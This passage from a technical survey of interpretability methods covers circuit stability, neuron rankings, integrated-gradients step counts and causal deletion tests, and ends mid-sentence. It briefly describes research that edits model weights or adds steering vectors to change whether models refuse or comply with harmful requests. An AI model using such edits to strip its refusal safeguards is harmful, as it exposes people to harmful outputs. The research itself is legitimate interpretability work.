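For each task and model, they calculated the mean Jaccard index between circuits from 100 bootstrap datasets, then did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. They left out paraphrases of the agreement prompts, which were too simple to paraphrase.

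| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
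| Agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits are the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.790 means about 88%. The last column has no agreement results, so its mean is not directly comparable with the other two. Across the five rows with all three results, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

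Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but fairly robust to changes in the prompts. The sensitivity to sampling noise is well supported, but the difference between the columns is harder to explain. A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original inputs, some of them repeated, but the repetition alone should not make the bootstrap less stable. The averages from two bootstrap datasets of size N should differ by about as much as the averages from two new datasets of size N, since the variance of the difference is about 2σ²/N in both cases. The new datasets may have been larger, but the paper does not give the number of inputs in either kind.

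The error rates also suggest that something other than the redrawing changed. On the names task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama 3.2 1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts. The circuit from the original dataset disagreed on 65%, so resampling did not cause the errors. Circuits from the new datasets disagreed on 15%. The circuits that reproduced the model's answers better were also more stable. The low bootstrap figures for this task come from circuits that did not explain the behaviour well.

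### Small circuits and the bar of 0.8

Many of these circuits are tiny. In the Instruct model, Méloux and colleagues found circuits with between 3 and 33 edges under different settings. GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge, and without it the bootstrap mean falls to 0.50.

When sets are small, a difference of one or two members lowers the Jaccard index a lot. If two circuits of seven edges differ by one edge each, they share six of eight distinct edges, and the index is 0.75. Two sets of 1,000 neurons could differ by about 110 neurons each and still have an index of 0.80. The number of edges can also change from one dataset to the next, which lowers the index even when one circuit contains the other. For example, a circuit of 7 edges inside one of 12 has an index of 0.58.

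This matters for the paper's main recommendation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. In their own results, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold, which they describe as tentative. The threshold would suit lists of hundreds of neurons better than circuits of seven edges.

### How much scores vary between inputs

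To find out where the instability starts, Méloux and colleagues also measured how much each edge's score varies from one input to the next. They computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by replacing its activation with the value from a contrasting prompt. The coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of these exact effects was about 0.5. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the same effect from a single gradient, the CV was often above 1. The estimates had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger factor, which made the CV higher.

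The number of inputs needed for a given relative precision grows with the square of the CV. Bringing the standard error down to 10% of the mean takes 25 inputs at a CV of 0.5 and 100 at a CV of 1. For many edges, the gradient estimate therefore needs at least four times as many inputs as the exact effect, though each input takes far less compute.

Unlike the single-gradient version, IG averages the gradient along a path. This might remove some of the extra variation, but the experiment did not test that. It also covered only one small model, because exact effects for every edge take so much computation. The CV of 0.5 is still relevant to IG, because it shows that even a method with no approximation error would need a reasonable number of inputs.

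### Changing the settings on the same data

A ranking can change even when the data stay the same. On the years task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of score, averaging rule and replacement activation, and compared each resulting circuit with a "median circuit". One combination used the median over inputs instead of the sum, and activations from contrasting prompts instead of mean activations. Its circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit.

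Part of that drop comes from the difference in size between the two circuits, which had 10 and 28 edges and so could not have had an index above 0.36. Even so, they shared only about three edges. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% to 20% of prompts, so checking only the error rate would not have shown that their edges were different.

The choice of edges is not arbitrary, though. In a larger experiment on the years task in GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the data and several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 44 of them appeared in at least half of the circuits. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%. An average Jaccard index does not show these differences in frequency, because it gives every edge the same weight. Reporting how often each unit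 is selected would show which units in a list are dependable.

### Enlarging the dataset

For neurons, the clearest measurements come from Wang and colleagues, whose method RACE needs no gradients. It compares each neuron's contribution with the total output of its own MLP block. Suppose neuron A adds the vector (3, 1) and neuron B adds (1, −1). The block's output is (4, 0), which points along the first axis and has a length of 4. A contributes 3 in that direction and B contributes 1, so these are their scores. The parts at right angles to the output cancel out. In symbols, the score is

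e_j = h_j × (v_j · d)

where h_j is the neuron's activation, v_j is its outgoing vector and d is the direction of the block's output, scaled to length 1. The scores of all the neurons in a block add up to the length of its output. This resembles completeness, but for the block's output and not for the model's answer. A neuron can therefore score highly under RACE without affecting which token the model predicts.

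RACE ranks neurons by a lower bound, which is the average score minus a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is calculated as if every token position were an independent observation. The 378 programming problems in RACE's main dataset, MBPP+, produced 98,560 positions, or about 260 per problem. Ten problems would therefore count as about 2,600 observations, and the penalty would be only about 3% of a neuron's standard deviation. With a penalty this small, the ranking is probably close to a ranking by plain averages. If scores within a problem have a correlation of 0.1, the true variance of the average is about 27 times as large as RACE assumes, so the penalty should be about five times as large.

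Wang and colleagues tested how quickly the ranking stabilizes by scoring the neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on subsets of the 378 problems. They compared the top neurons in each layer with the top neurons from all 378.

| Problems used | Top 1% of MLP neurons | Top 10% of MLP neurons | Top 1% of attention units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
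| 200 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 378 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each layer has 9,728 MLP neurons, so the top 1% is about 97. With 10 problems, about 71 of them match the full-data list, and with 100 problems, about 87 match. Even with 10 problems, the overlap is far above chance, which would give an index of about 0.005.

These figures overstate how well two researchers with separate datasets would agree. Each larger subset contains all the problems in the smaller ones, and the full set of 378 contains them all. The subset of 300 therefore makes up 79% of the data it is compared with. As a subset grows towards the full set, the overlap has to approach 1, however noisy the scores are. The experiment also used only one random order of problems, so it doesn't show how much the overlap varies from one order to another.

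A rough correction is possible. If problems are independent, the difference between a neuron's average on n of the 378 problems and its average on all of them has variance

σ² × (1/n − 1/378)

For two separate sets of n problems, the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n, so two separate sets of 100 should differ about as much as a subset of 44 differs from the full set. Interpolating between the table's values for 10 and 50 gives a Jaccard index of about 0.70 for the top 1% of MLP neurons, well below the 0.82 for a subset of 100. For two separate sets of 200, the estimate is about 0.78. Reaching 0.89 would take about 850 problems in each set, more than twice as many as MBPP+ contains.

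These estimates assume that RACE ranks neurons much as a plain average would, and that overlap depends only on the variance of the difference. They apply only to this score. An IG score may well vary more from prompt to prompt, because it depends on gradients through all the later layers, and it would then need more inputs.

### More positions in the same prompts

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept all 378 problems but selected neurons using only the first token of each answer. They dropped any selected neurons that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text, then silenced the rest. The model's accuracy on MBPP+ fell from 82% to 3% when the neurons were chosen from all positions, but only to 70% when they were chosen from first tokens alone.

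They attribute the difference to the number of observations. That may be part of the explanation, but the first token of an answer is also an unusual position, because the model has written little of the program by then. Using one random position from each answer would separate the two explanations. If the neurons chosen that way had nearly the same effect as the full selection, the number of positions would matter less than where they are.

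### Effects that level off early

A study of speech suggests a much smaller number of inputs. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) searched four models that accept audio for neurons that respond to angry, fearful, happy, sad or neutral speech. They measured how often each neuron's gate was positive for each emotion, then subtracted the rate for the runner-up emotion from the rate for the top one. A neuron with a positive gate on 60% of tokens in angry speech and 45% in happy speech, its runner-up, scores 0.15 for anger. The score uses neither gradients nor the size of the activation.

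They selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, using only recordings that the model had classified correctly. As they added recordings, the effect of intervening on these neurons levelled off at about 50 recordings per emotion for both English and Mandarin speech, so they used 50 in the rest of the study.

However, Zhao and colleagues do not report whether the lists of neurons had also stopped changing. An effect can level off while the list is still changing, because the neurons near the cut-off contribute little. Suppose a set has 100 neurons, of which 70 have an effect of 1 each and the other 30 are drawn from hundreds of neurons with an effect of 0.1 each. If two datasets produce sets that share only the 70 stronger neurons, the sets have a Jaccard index of only 0.54, but both have a total effect of 73.

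The same can happen even with stronger neurons if several of them do the same job. Accuracy can also reach a floor, because once disabling a set removes the behaviour, disabling a better set cannot lower accuracy further. Small test sets also hide small differences. Zhao and colleagues tested on at most 150 recordings per emotion, so an average accuracy over five emotions has a standard error of up to about 1.8 percentage points. Comparisons on the same recordings are more precise, but they could still miss a gain of half a percentage point.

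The effect does not always level off so early. When Wang and colleagues silenced neurons selected using different numbers of programming problems, the results rose and fell unevenly for small and medium sets, and the effect was most specific to programming with all 378 problems. Their measure divides the loss of accuracy on programming by the loss on unrelated tests, so a wrongly included neuron can lower the score by reducing accuracy on those tests. An experiment that measures only the target behaviour would miss this harm. Fifty recordings per emotion is therefore a reasonable guide to how many inputs are needed to change a model's accuracy on emotions, but not to how many are needed to identify the neurons involved.

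### Cut-offs and layers

In the table for Qwen3-4B, the top 10% of MLP neurons was more stable than the top 1%. With 50 problems, the overlap index was 0.79 for the top 10% and 0.71 for the top 1%. Chance explains some of the difference, since two random sets of 10% have an index of 0.053.

The shape of the score distribution may explain much of the rest. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 24% of the neurons in the top 1% are within a tenth of a standard deviation of the cut-off, compared with about 16% of those in the top 10%. The same amount of noise therefore replaces a larger share of the shorter list. This is consistent with the finding that the first few neurons are the most stable, because the shorter list contains 97 neurons per layer.

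The attention units showed the reverse, with an overlap at 100 problems of 0.93 for the top 1% and 0.90 for the top 10%. This could happen if a few units score far higher than the others. Many of the top attention units may also be general-purpose. Wang and colleagues compared the top 1% for mathematics, programming and Wikipedia text, and found that the units common to all three made up 26% of the combined set for attention but 8.5% for MLP neurons. A stable ranking of attention units is therefore weaker evidence that those units are specific to programming.

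Whether researchers rank neurons within each layer or across the whole model also matters. RACE scores tend to be higher in later layers, so a single list for the whole model would contain mostly neurons from those layers. Wang and colleagues avoid this by taking the same share from every layer. However, this means selecting 97 neurons even from a layer that has little to do with the behaviour, and noise may decide which ones. The published overlaps are averages over all 36 layers, so they don't show whether rankings in some layers stabilise with far fewer inputs than in others.

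### Model size

Méloux and colleagues report that circuits are less stable in larger models. Under the bootstrap, the names task had an index of 0.67 in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and 0.39 in Llama 3.2 1B. The difference almost disappeared with new datasets, where the figures were 0.88 and 0.86. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, and they tested no model larger than 1 billion parameters. Among the loops Lazaridis and colleagues compared, the larger Gemma model had the more consistent top neurons.

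The number of neurons has only a small effect by itself. Llama 3.1 8B has about 12 times as many as GPT-2 small, but this raises the highest score likely to arise by chance only from about 4.6 to 5.1 standard errors, so a neuron needs about 24% more inputs to exceed that score. If rankings in large models turn out to be much less stable, the more likely cause is greater variation between inputs, or more neurons that can replace each other.

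### Mixing different kinds of prompt

Adding more inputs of one kind does not make up for leaving out other kinds. When Zhao and colleagues selected emotion neurons separately in eight languages, the sets for any two languages usually had a Jaccard index below 0.10. The full rankings agreed somewhat better, with Spearman correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in two of the models and up to about 0.6 in another.

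They explain this by dividing a neuron's score in one language into three parts: an effect common to all languages, a deviation specific to that language, and sampling noise. If the deviations have variance τ² and the scores of single inputs have variance v, then an average over L languages with n inputs each has an error variance of

τ²/L + v/(L × n)

Suppose τ² is 1 and v is 50. With 50 inputs in one language, the error variance is 1 + 1 = 2. With 500 inputs in that language, it is 1.1, and adding more inputs in the same language cannot bring it below 1. With 400 inputs split evenly across eight languages, it is 0.25. The same reasoning applies to prompt templates, if the templates are a fair sample of the ways the behaviour can arise.

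Zhao and colleagues estimate that sampling noise accounts for only 13% to 22% of the apparent differences between languages. Their calculation treats tokens as independent, so the true share is probably higher. The data for each language also come from a single collection of recordings, so some of the apparent differences between languages may reflect differences between acted and natural speech.

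Pooling the languages worked better than using one. The measure was how much more the accuracy on an emotion fell when its own neurons were silenced than when those for other emotions were. In Kimi-Audio, the difference was 13.7 percentage points for the best single-language set and 17.6 for a set based on all eight languages. The pooled set ranks neurons by their average score across languages, minus a small penalty for variation between them. Increasing the penalty made the results worse, and ranking each neuron by its score in its weakest language did worst in most cases. A large penalty favours neurons that are uniformly weak and can reject good neurons whose scores are noisy because one language has few recordings.

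Rewording the same items adds much less. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank attention heads and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small by the gradients of the model's parameters. They used 100 items for the names task, varied the number of paraphrases of each from 2 to 15, and checked how well the ranking recovered 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task. Average precision, which is 1 when all 26 heads come first, stayed between 0.65 and 0.68. The share of the top ten heads that were on the earlier list was 97% with 2 paraphrases and 87% with 15. This test measures agreement with a published list, not the ranking's stability, but it gives no reason to expect that a seventh or eighth wording of the same item would help much.

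### A direct test for neuron rankings

Each of these studies lacks something a direct test would need. Méloux and colleagues measured overlap with IG scores, but for edges rather than neurons. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap of neuron sets as N grew, but with a score that doesn't depend on the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues increased the number of inputs but reported only the effects of intervening. Ali and colleagues varied N for IG scores of neurons, but measured accuracy after pruning and not which neurons they had pruned.

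The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could write 2,000 prompts for one behaviour, spread over at least 20 templates, and compute the IG score of every neuron on every prompt once. At the speed Ali and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, this would take about 2.6 hours. Storing one number per neuron and prompt would take about 3.7 gigabytes. Every later step would reuse the stored scores, so the researcher could redraw the inputs thousands of times without running the model again.

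For each N from 10 to 1,000, the researcher would draw two sets with no prompts in common, rank the neurons on each, and record the overlap between the top k neurons for several values of k. Repeating this 100 times would show the average overlap and its spread. Half of the draws should mix all the templates, while the other half should give each set its own templates. A ranking for an unrelated behaviour would serve as a control. Ablating each set's top neurons separately on new prompts would show whether removing different neurons has the same effect.

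If the overlap keeps rising with N in both kinds of draw, the ranking needs more inputs. If it rises when the templates are mixed but levels off well below 1 when the sets use different templates, the researcher should write new templates, because more prompts from the same ones will not help. If the overlap stays low but both lists have equal effects on the new prompts, the neurons are probably interchangeable, and searching longer for a single correct list would not help.

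## How many integration steps are needed

Adding inputs does not help if IG averages the gradient at too few points on each path. The neuron studies described so far mostly use 5 to 20 points. Researchers who use IG to score prompt tokens have often needed hundreds.

### From an integral to a sum

There are two common ways to place the points. The end-point rule divides the path into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each one. The midpoint rule takes it in the middle of each step. Suppose a neuron moves a distance of 1 from its baseline, and its gradient at a fraction α of the way along is 3α². The exact score is 1, and the two rules give:

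| Steps (m) | End-point rule | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.155 | 0.9975 |
| 20 | 1.076 | 0.9994 |
| 100 | 1.015 | 0.99998 |

The end-point rule overestimates the integral here because the gradient is rising, so the gradient at the end of each step is above the average for that step. If g(α) is the gradient, the error is roughly (g(1) − g(0))/(2m), and doubling m halves it. With the midpoint rule, the errors on either side of each point nearly cancel. The remaining error is about (g′(1) − g′(0))/(24m²) in size, so doubling m divides it by four.

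These rates hold only if the gradient changes smoothly. If it jumps, as it can in a network with ReLU units, the midpoint rule's error also shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. A narrow spike is worse. Suppose the gradient is 50 over one hundredth of the path and zero elsewhere, so the exact score is 0.5. With 20 steps, either no point lands on the spike and the estimate is 0, or one does and the estimate is 50/20 = 2.5.

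With a single step, the end-point rule uses only the gradient at the neuron's actual activation. If the baseline is zero, IG then equals gradient × activation.

### The completeness gap

Exact IG scores add up to the change in output. The completeness gap is the difference between that change and the sum of the computed scores, often given as a percentage of the change. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps until the gap is within 5%.

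For neurons, this check works when all the neurons in a layer move along the path together. The researcher runs the model once more with every neuron in the layer at its baseline and compares the drop in output with the sum of the layer's scores. The check does not work for IG-inputs, whose scores need not be complete even when they are exact.

A small gap does not guarantee accurate scores. As Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, positive and negative errors partly cancel in the sum, so the gap is only a lower bound on the total error. Take two neurons that both move from 0 to 1, and let the output be

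F = h₁² + (2h₂ − h₂²)

Each neuron contributes 1. Along the path the gradients are 2α for h₁ and 2 − 2α for h₂, so the end-point rule gives scores of 1 + 1/m and 1 − 1/m. With one step the scores are 2 and 0, and with ten they are 1.1 and 0.9. They add up to 2 for any m, so the gap is always zero. If a third neuron adds 1.04 × h₃ to the output and also moves from 0 to 1, it should rank first, but h₁ scores higher when m is below 25.

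### Step counts for tokens

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured the gap for text classifiers based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*. For 100 texts from each of three datasets, they recorded the smallest number of steps at which the gap fell to 5%. With the large version of BERT on news articles, more than 60 of the 100 texts reached 5% within 100 steps, and 98 reached it within 1,000. At least 95 texts reached it within 1,000 steps in every combination of model and dataset.

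Some of the remaining texts still had gaps of more than 700% at 5,000 steps. The gap also didn't fall steadily as steps were added. For one text it was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, because the finer grid included a sharp rise in the gradient that fell between the points of the coarser one. A text's gap could therefore reach 5% by chance and then rise again, so the reported step counts are probably too low for reliable convergence. Makino and colleagues recommend choosing the number of steps separately for each text, for example by doubling it until the gap settles.

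Newer models also need many steps. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, scored the tokens of reasoning questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The average gap changed little after about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen's gap varied more and took longer to settle, so they used 1,000 steps for it. They suggest that differences in architecture may explain this.

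The highest counts come from *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), which scored tokens by their effect on how uncertain SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was about an answer. For one invented medical question, it averaged IG over 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. One question with a strict tolerance does not show that 2,048 points are usually necessary.

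Their earlier, coarser calculations gave similar token rankings even when the gaps were large. They first used Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that picks baselines and points on the path at random. On four invented questions, rankings from different numbers of samples had a median Spearman correlation of 0.995, but the median gap was 0.065, well above the tolerance of 0.01. With a zero baseline, the correlation was still 0.984, although the gap was 0.64 on an uncertainty measure that runs only from 0 to 1. Someone who needs only a ranking may therefore need fewer steps than it takes to bring the gap within tolerance. However, two coarse rankings can agree with each other and still differ from the exact one.

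### Step counts inside a network

The closest test on a large language model is in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026). They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked it to describe those preferences. Only some versions of the model described them accurately, and they wanted to know whether these versions used the same internal parts for choosing and for describing.

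The units they scored were the outputs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added during training, and not MLP neurons. They turned all the adapters up together from off to on, used the midpoint rule, and averaged the scores over 50 inputs per task. For each version, they then calculated the cosine similarity between its scores for choosing and its scores for describing. Their main result is the difference in average similarity between 32 accurate versions and 32 inaccurate ones:

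| Steps (m) | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

Atkinson and colleagues found that the direction of their result stabilised by four steps, but its size was still drifting down at seven, the most they tried. They nevertheless conclude that the estimate stabilises by four steps. Going from three steps to four tripled the result, even though the points changed only slightly, from 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 of the path to 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The gradients therefore probably change sharply somewhere along the path. An average over many units and 64 versions of a model should settle in fewer steps than a list of the top 100 units.

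The choice of integration rule mattered a great deal here because the metric was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from those it makes with the adapters fully on. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the end of the path, so its gradient there is also zero. A one-step rule that uses only the gradient at the end point would therefore have given every unit a score of zero.

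In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) checked both the gap and the ranking, but in image models. They extended conductance from single neurons to chains of neurons. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they scored 16,384 chains on 1,012 images of the digit 3 and used the scores at 512 steps as the reference.

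The gap was already below 1% at 8 steps, but the lists of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 chains needed 64 steps to share more than 90% of their members with the reference lists on the vast majority of images. A researcher who stopped once the gap was below 5% would therefore have stopped too early. At 8 steps, every chain scored exactly zero on 179 of the images, compared with 38 images at 16 steps.

A larger model needed more steps. In ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer that classifies images, the gap for one class of images was 1.8% at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. These gaps are for the class average, so errors on different images may have partly cancelled.

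Small step counts are still common in work on language models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used EAP-IG with 10 steps to find the connections through which an added vector makes a model refuse requests or comply with them. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about a tenth of the connections preserved 85% of the effect. Ten steps were therefore enough to find such a set, though more steps might have found a smaller one.

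Neuron scores may need fewer steps than token scores, because a path that changes one layer's activations affects only the later layers, and using a similar prompt as the baseline shortens the path. There is less reason to expect this of IG-inputs and EAP-IG, because they usually send each blend through the whole model, as token-level IG does. But none of these experiments measured how the top-k MLP neurons in a language model change with m.

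That would be easy to check on a few dozen prompts. Under the end-point rule, the points for 40 steps include those for 10 and 20, so 40 gradient evaluations per prompt are enough to compare all three rankings. If the top 100 neurons are nearly the same at 20 and 40 steps, 20 steps are probably enough for those prompts.

### Getting more from each step

Swain and Singhi place the points where the gradient changes fastest. Their method, RiemannOpt, starts from a bound on the error of a sum that uses the gradient at the start of each step:

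error ≲ ½ × Σ |g′(α_i)| × (α_{i+1} − α_i)²

They first compute the gradient at 128 evenly spaced points for 200 images. They use the differences between neighbouring points to estimate how fast the gradient changes at each place on the path, averaged over images and pixels. They then search for the positions that minimize the bound and reuse them for every other image.

For example, suppose the gradient changes at a rate of 16 over the first fifth of the path and at a rate of 1 over the rest. With twenty evenly spaced steps, four fall in the first fifth and the error bound is 0.10. Putting ten steps in the first fifth and ten in the rest lowers the bound to 0.064 for the same amount of computing.

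On the image classifier Inception, the method reduced the average completeness gap of ordinary IG from 71% to 40% at 16 steps, and from 37% to 22% at 32. At 128 steps it made almost no difference (6.6% and 6.5%). It works because the gradient changes at roughly the same point on the integration path for most images, soon after the picture becomes bright enough to recognise. But Makino and colleagues found that in BERT this point varied greatly from text to text, so positions chosen on some prompts might work badly for others. Swain and Singhi did not test language models or neurons.

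A large gap need not matter for every purpose. Swain and Singhi measured a gap of 37% at about 32 steps, but *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) found that, on the same type of classifier, using more steps than that did little to improve IG's scores on tests of how well it picks out the important parts of an image.

A second proposal changes the score itself. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the IG scores from many baselines spread along the path between the original baseline and the input. They prove that this is the same as one integral in which the gradient at each point has a weight. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight is α, so gradients near the original baseline count for little:

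score = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ α × g(α) dα

If the gradient contains noise that is independent from point to point, this weighting cuts the variance of the score to a third. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this on three functions of three variables but did not test it on a neural network.

The gain is smaller than it sounds because the weighting also shrinks the score. With a constant gradient, the score falls to half its value while the standard deviation of the noise falls to 58%, so the noise grows relative to the score. The weighting helps only when the useful part of the gradient lies near the input. The scores also no longer satisfy ordinary completeness, because they add up to the output minus its average along the path. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, faster than the 1/√m of random sampling, but ordinary IG with evenly spaced points already has that advantage.

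### Spending 3,000 gradient passes

With a fixed amount of computing, using more steps per input means using fewer inputs. Suppose a researcher can run 3,000 gradient passes. On each prompt, a neuron's gradient is 0.03α² plus a constant that varies between prompts with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.010. The neuron moves a distance of 1, so its true average score is 0.010 and its CV is 1. The total error below is the square root of the sum of the squared sampling error and the squared integration error.

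| Inputs × steps | Sampling error | Integration error, end-point | Total, end-point | Integration error, midpoint | Total, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 100 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | Almost 0 | 0.0018 |
| 300 × 10 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | Almost 0 | 0.0006 |
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Nearly all the error comes from the choice of prompts with 30 inputs and 100 steps, and from integration with 3,000 inputs and one step. Using 300 inputs and ten steps is the best of these three options under either rule, but its total error is almost three times as large with the end-point rule as with the midpoint rule. The best split is about 125 inputs with 24 steps for the end-point rule, and about 750 inputs with 4 steps for the midpoint rule.

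The effect on a ranking can be worse. Suppose a second neuron has a constant gradient on each prompt, an average score of 0.011 and the same standard deviation as the first, and the two neurons' scores are independent. The second neuron should rank higher. Under the end-point rule, it does about 63% of the time with 30 prompts and 100 steps, but only 25% of the time with 300 prompts and 10 steps, because the rule then raises the first neuron's average to about 0.0116. Adding more prompts at 10 steps would make the wrong order more likely. The midpoint rule gives the correct order about 90% of the time with 300 prompts and 10 steps.

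Another option is to use 3,000 prompts and evaluate the gradient at one random point on each path, as Expected Gradients does. The average is unbiased, and its standard error in this example is about 0.00024, lower than for any split in the table. But the score on any single prompt is too noisy to use, which rules out methods that count the prompts on which a neuron passes a threshold. Narrow spikes in the gradient would also make the average much noisier.

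These figures assume that the prompts are independent. In the earlier example with 10 templates, 300 prompts were equivalent to only 44 independent ones, and 3,000 would be equivalent to 49. Beyond a few hundred prompts from the same templates, it is better to use extra passes for more integration steps or for prompts from new templates.

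## Whether high-ranked neurons cause the behaviour

Researchers have to change the top-ranked neurons to find out whether they affect the behaviour, however many inputs and integration steps went into the ranking. Some almost perfectly repeatable rankings fail this test, while edits based on some very unstable ones have worked.

### What a causal test needs

In the basic test, a researcher silences the top-k neurons and compares the effect with that of silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. A stricter control also matches the number of neurons silenced in each layer, because silencing neurons does more damage in some layers than in others. The test prompts should be separate from those used to choose the neurons. Testing an unrelated ability shows whether the whole model has got worse.

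Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. Silencing 500 selected neurons lowers its accuracy to 30%, while silencing 500 random neurons lowers it only to 78%. But silencing 500 random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones lowers it to 45%. Then 35 points of the 50-point drop would come from silencing that many neurons in those layers, and only 15 from the choice of neurons within them.

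A selection that passes contains neurons that the model relies on, at least under that kind of change. Other neurons might have the same effect. To show that the selected neurons are enough on their own, a researcher has to silence everything else, as Arora and colleagues did for grammar. The effect of amplifying the neurons has to be tested separately, because it can't be predicted from the effect of silencing them.

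### Stable rankings that fail

The most direct comparison of stability with causal effect is the row-deletion experiment by Eswar and colleagues, which covered five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Besides the lowest-ranked rows, they deleted the highest-ranked ones in a separate run. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose perplexity is 10.6 when intact, four of their ranking methods compare as follows:

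| Ranking method | Spearman correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Jaccard index of the 30% sets, 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backwards from the output one layer at a time. Wanda, a pruning method, multiplies the size of a row's weights by the size of its inputs. Wanda's ranking was the most stable, and deleting rows by that ranking did the most damage. The ranking is stable because Wanda's scores depend largely on the weights, which are the same whatever text the model reads. On Qwen3-8B, deleting Wanda's lowest-ranked rows gave a higher perplexity than deleting its highest-ranked ones, although the model was useless in both cases.

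Stability is not a bad sign, since IG was fairly stable and did the least damage of the four methods. Its results also changed little with the number of inputs. Deleting the lowest 30% of rows gave a perplexity of 123 when IG had scored 8 passages, 125 with 32 and 98 with 128, although the sets from 8 and 128 passages had a Jaccard index of only 0.76. Eight passages were therefore nearly enough for choosing which rows to discard. This is easier than finding the top 100 neurons, because a mistake matters less when the list contains hundreds of thousands of rows.

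Much of IG's success came from choosing the right layers. When Eswar and colleagues deleted random rows from anywhere in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose to 762,286. When they deleted random rows but took the same number from each layer as IG did, it rose only to 1,301. Deleting the rows IG chose gave 98, about 13 times lower. With LRP, random rows from the same layers gave a lower perplexity than the rows LRP chose, both on Llama (459 against 830) and on Qwen3-8B (649 against 724). At the bottom of its ranking, LRP apparently picked good layers but did no better than chance within them.

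A standard objection to deletion tests is that they put a network into states that never occurred in training, so the damage may come from those unfamiliar states rather than from losing something important. Eswar and colleagues reply that this effect cancels out because they delete equal numbers of rows from both ends of each ranking and subtract one result from the other. But it cancels only if both deletions disrupt the network equally, and deleting a row with a large typical output probably disrupts it more. The objection is weaker when an edit adds a behaviour to a model that otherwise still works, which they tried next.

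### Making a model refuse

For this second experiment, Eswar and colleagues used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in each of five categories. Their metric compared the logits of words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They looked for rows that favoured compliance more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and gave lower priority to rows that matter for ordinary text. They then deleted the top-ranked rows and used a classifier to count refusals on 500 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

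They ran the layer-matched control on LRP's rows in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with three random draws for each category:

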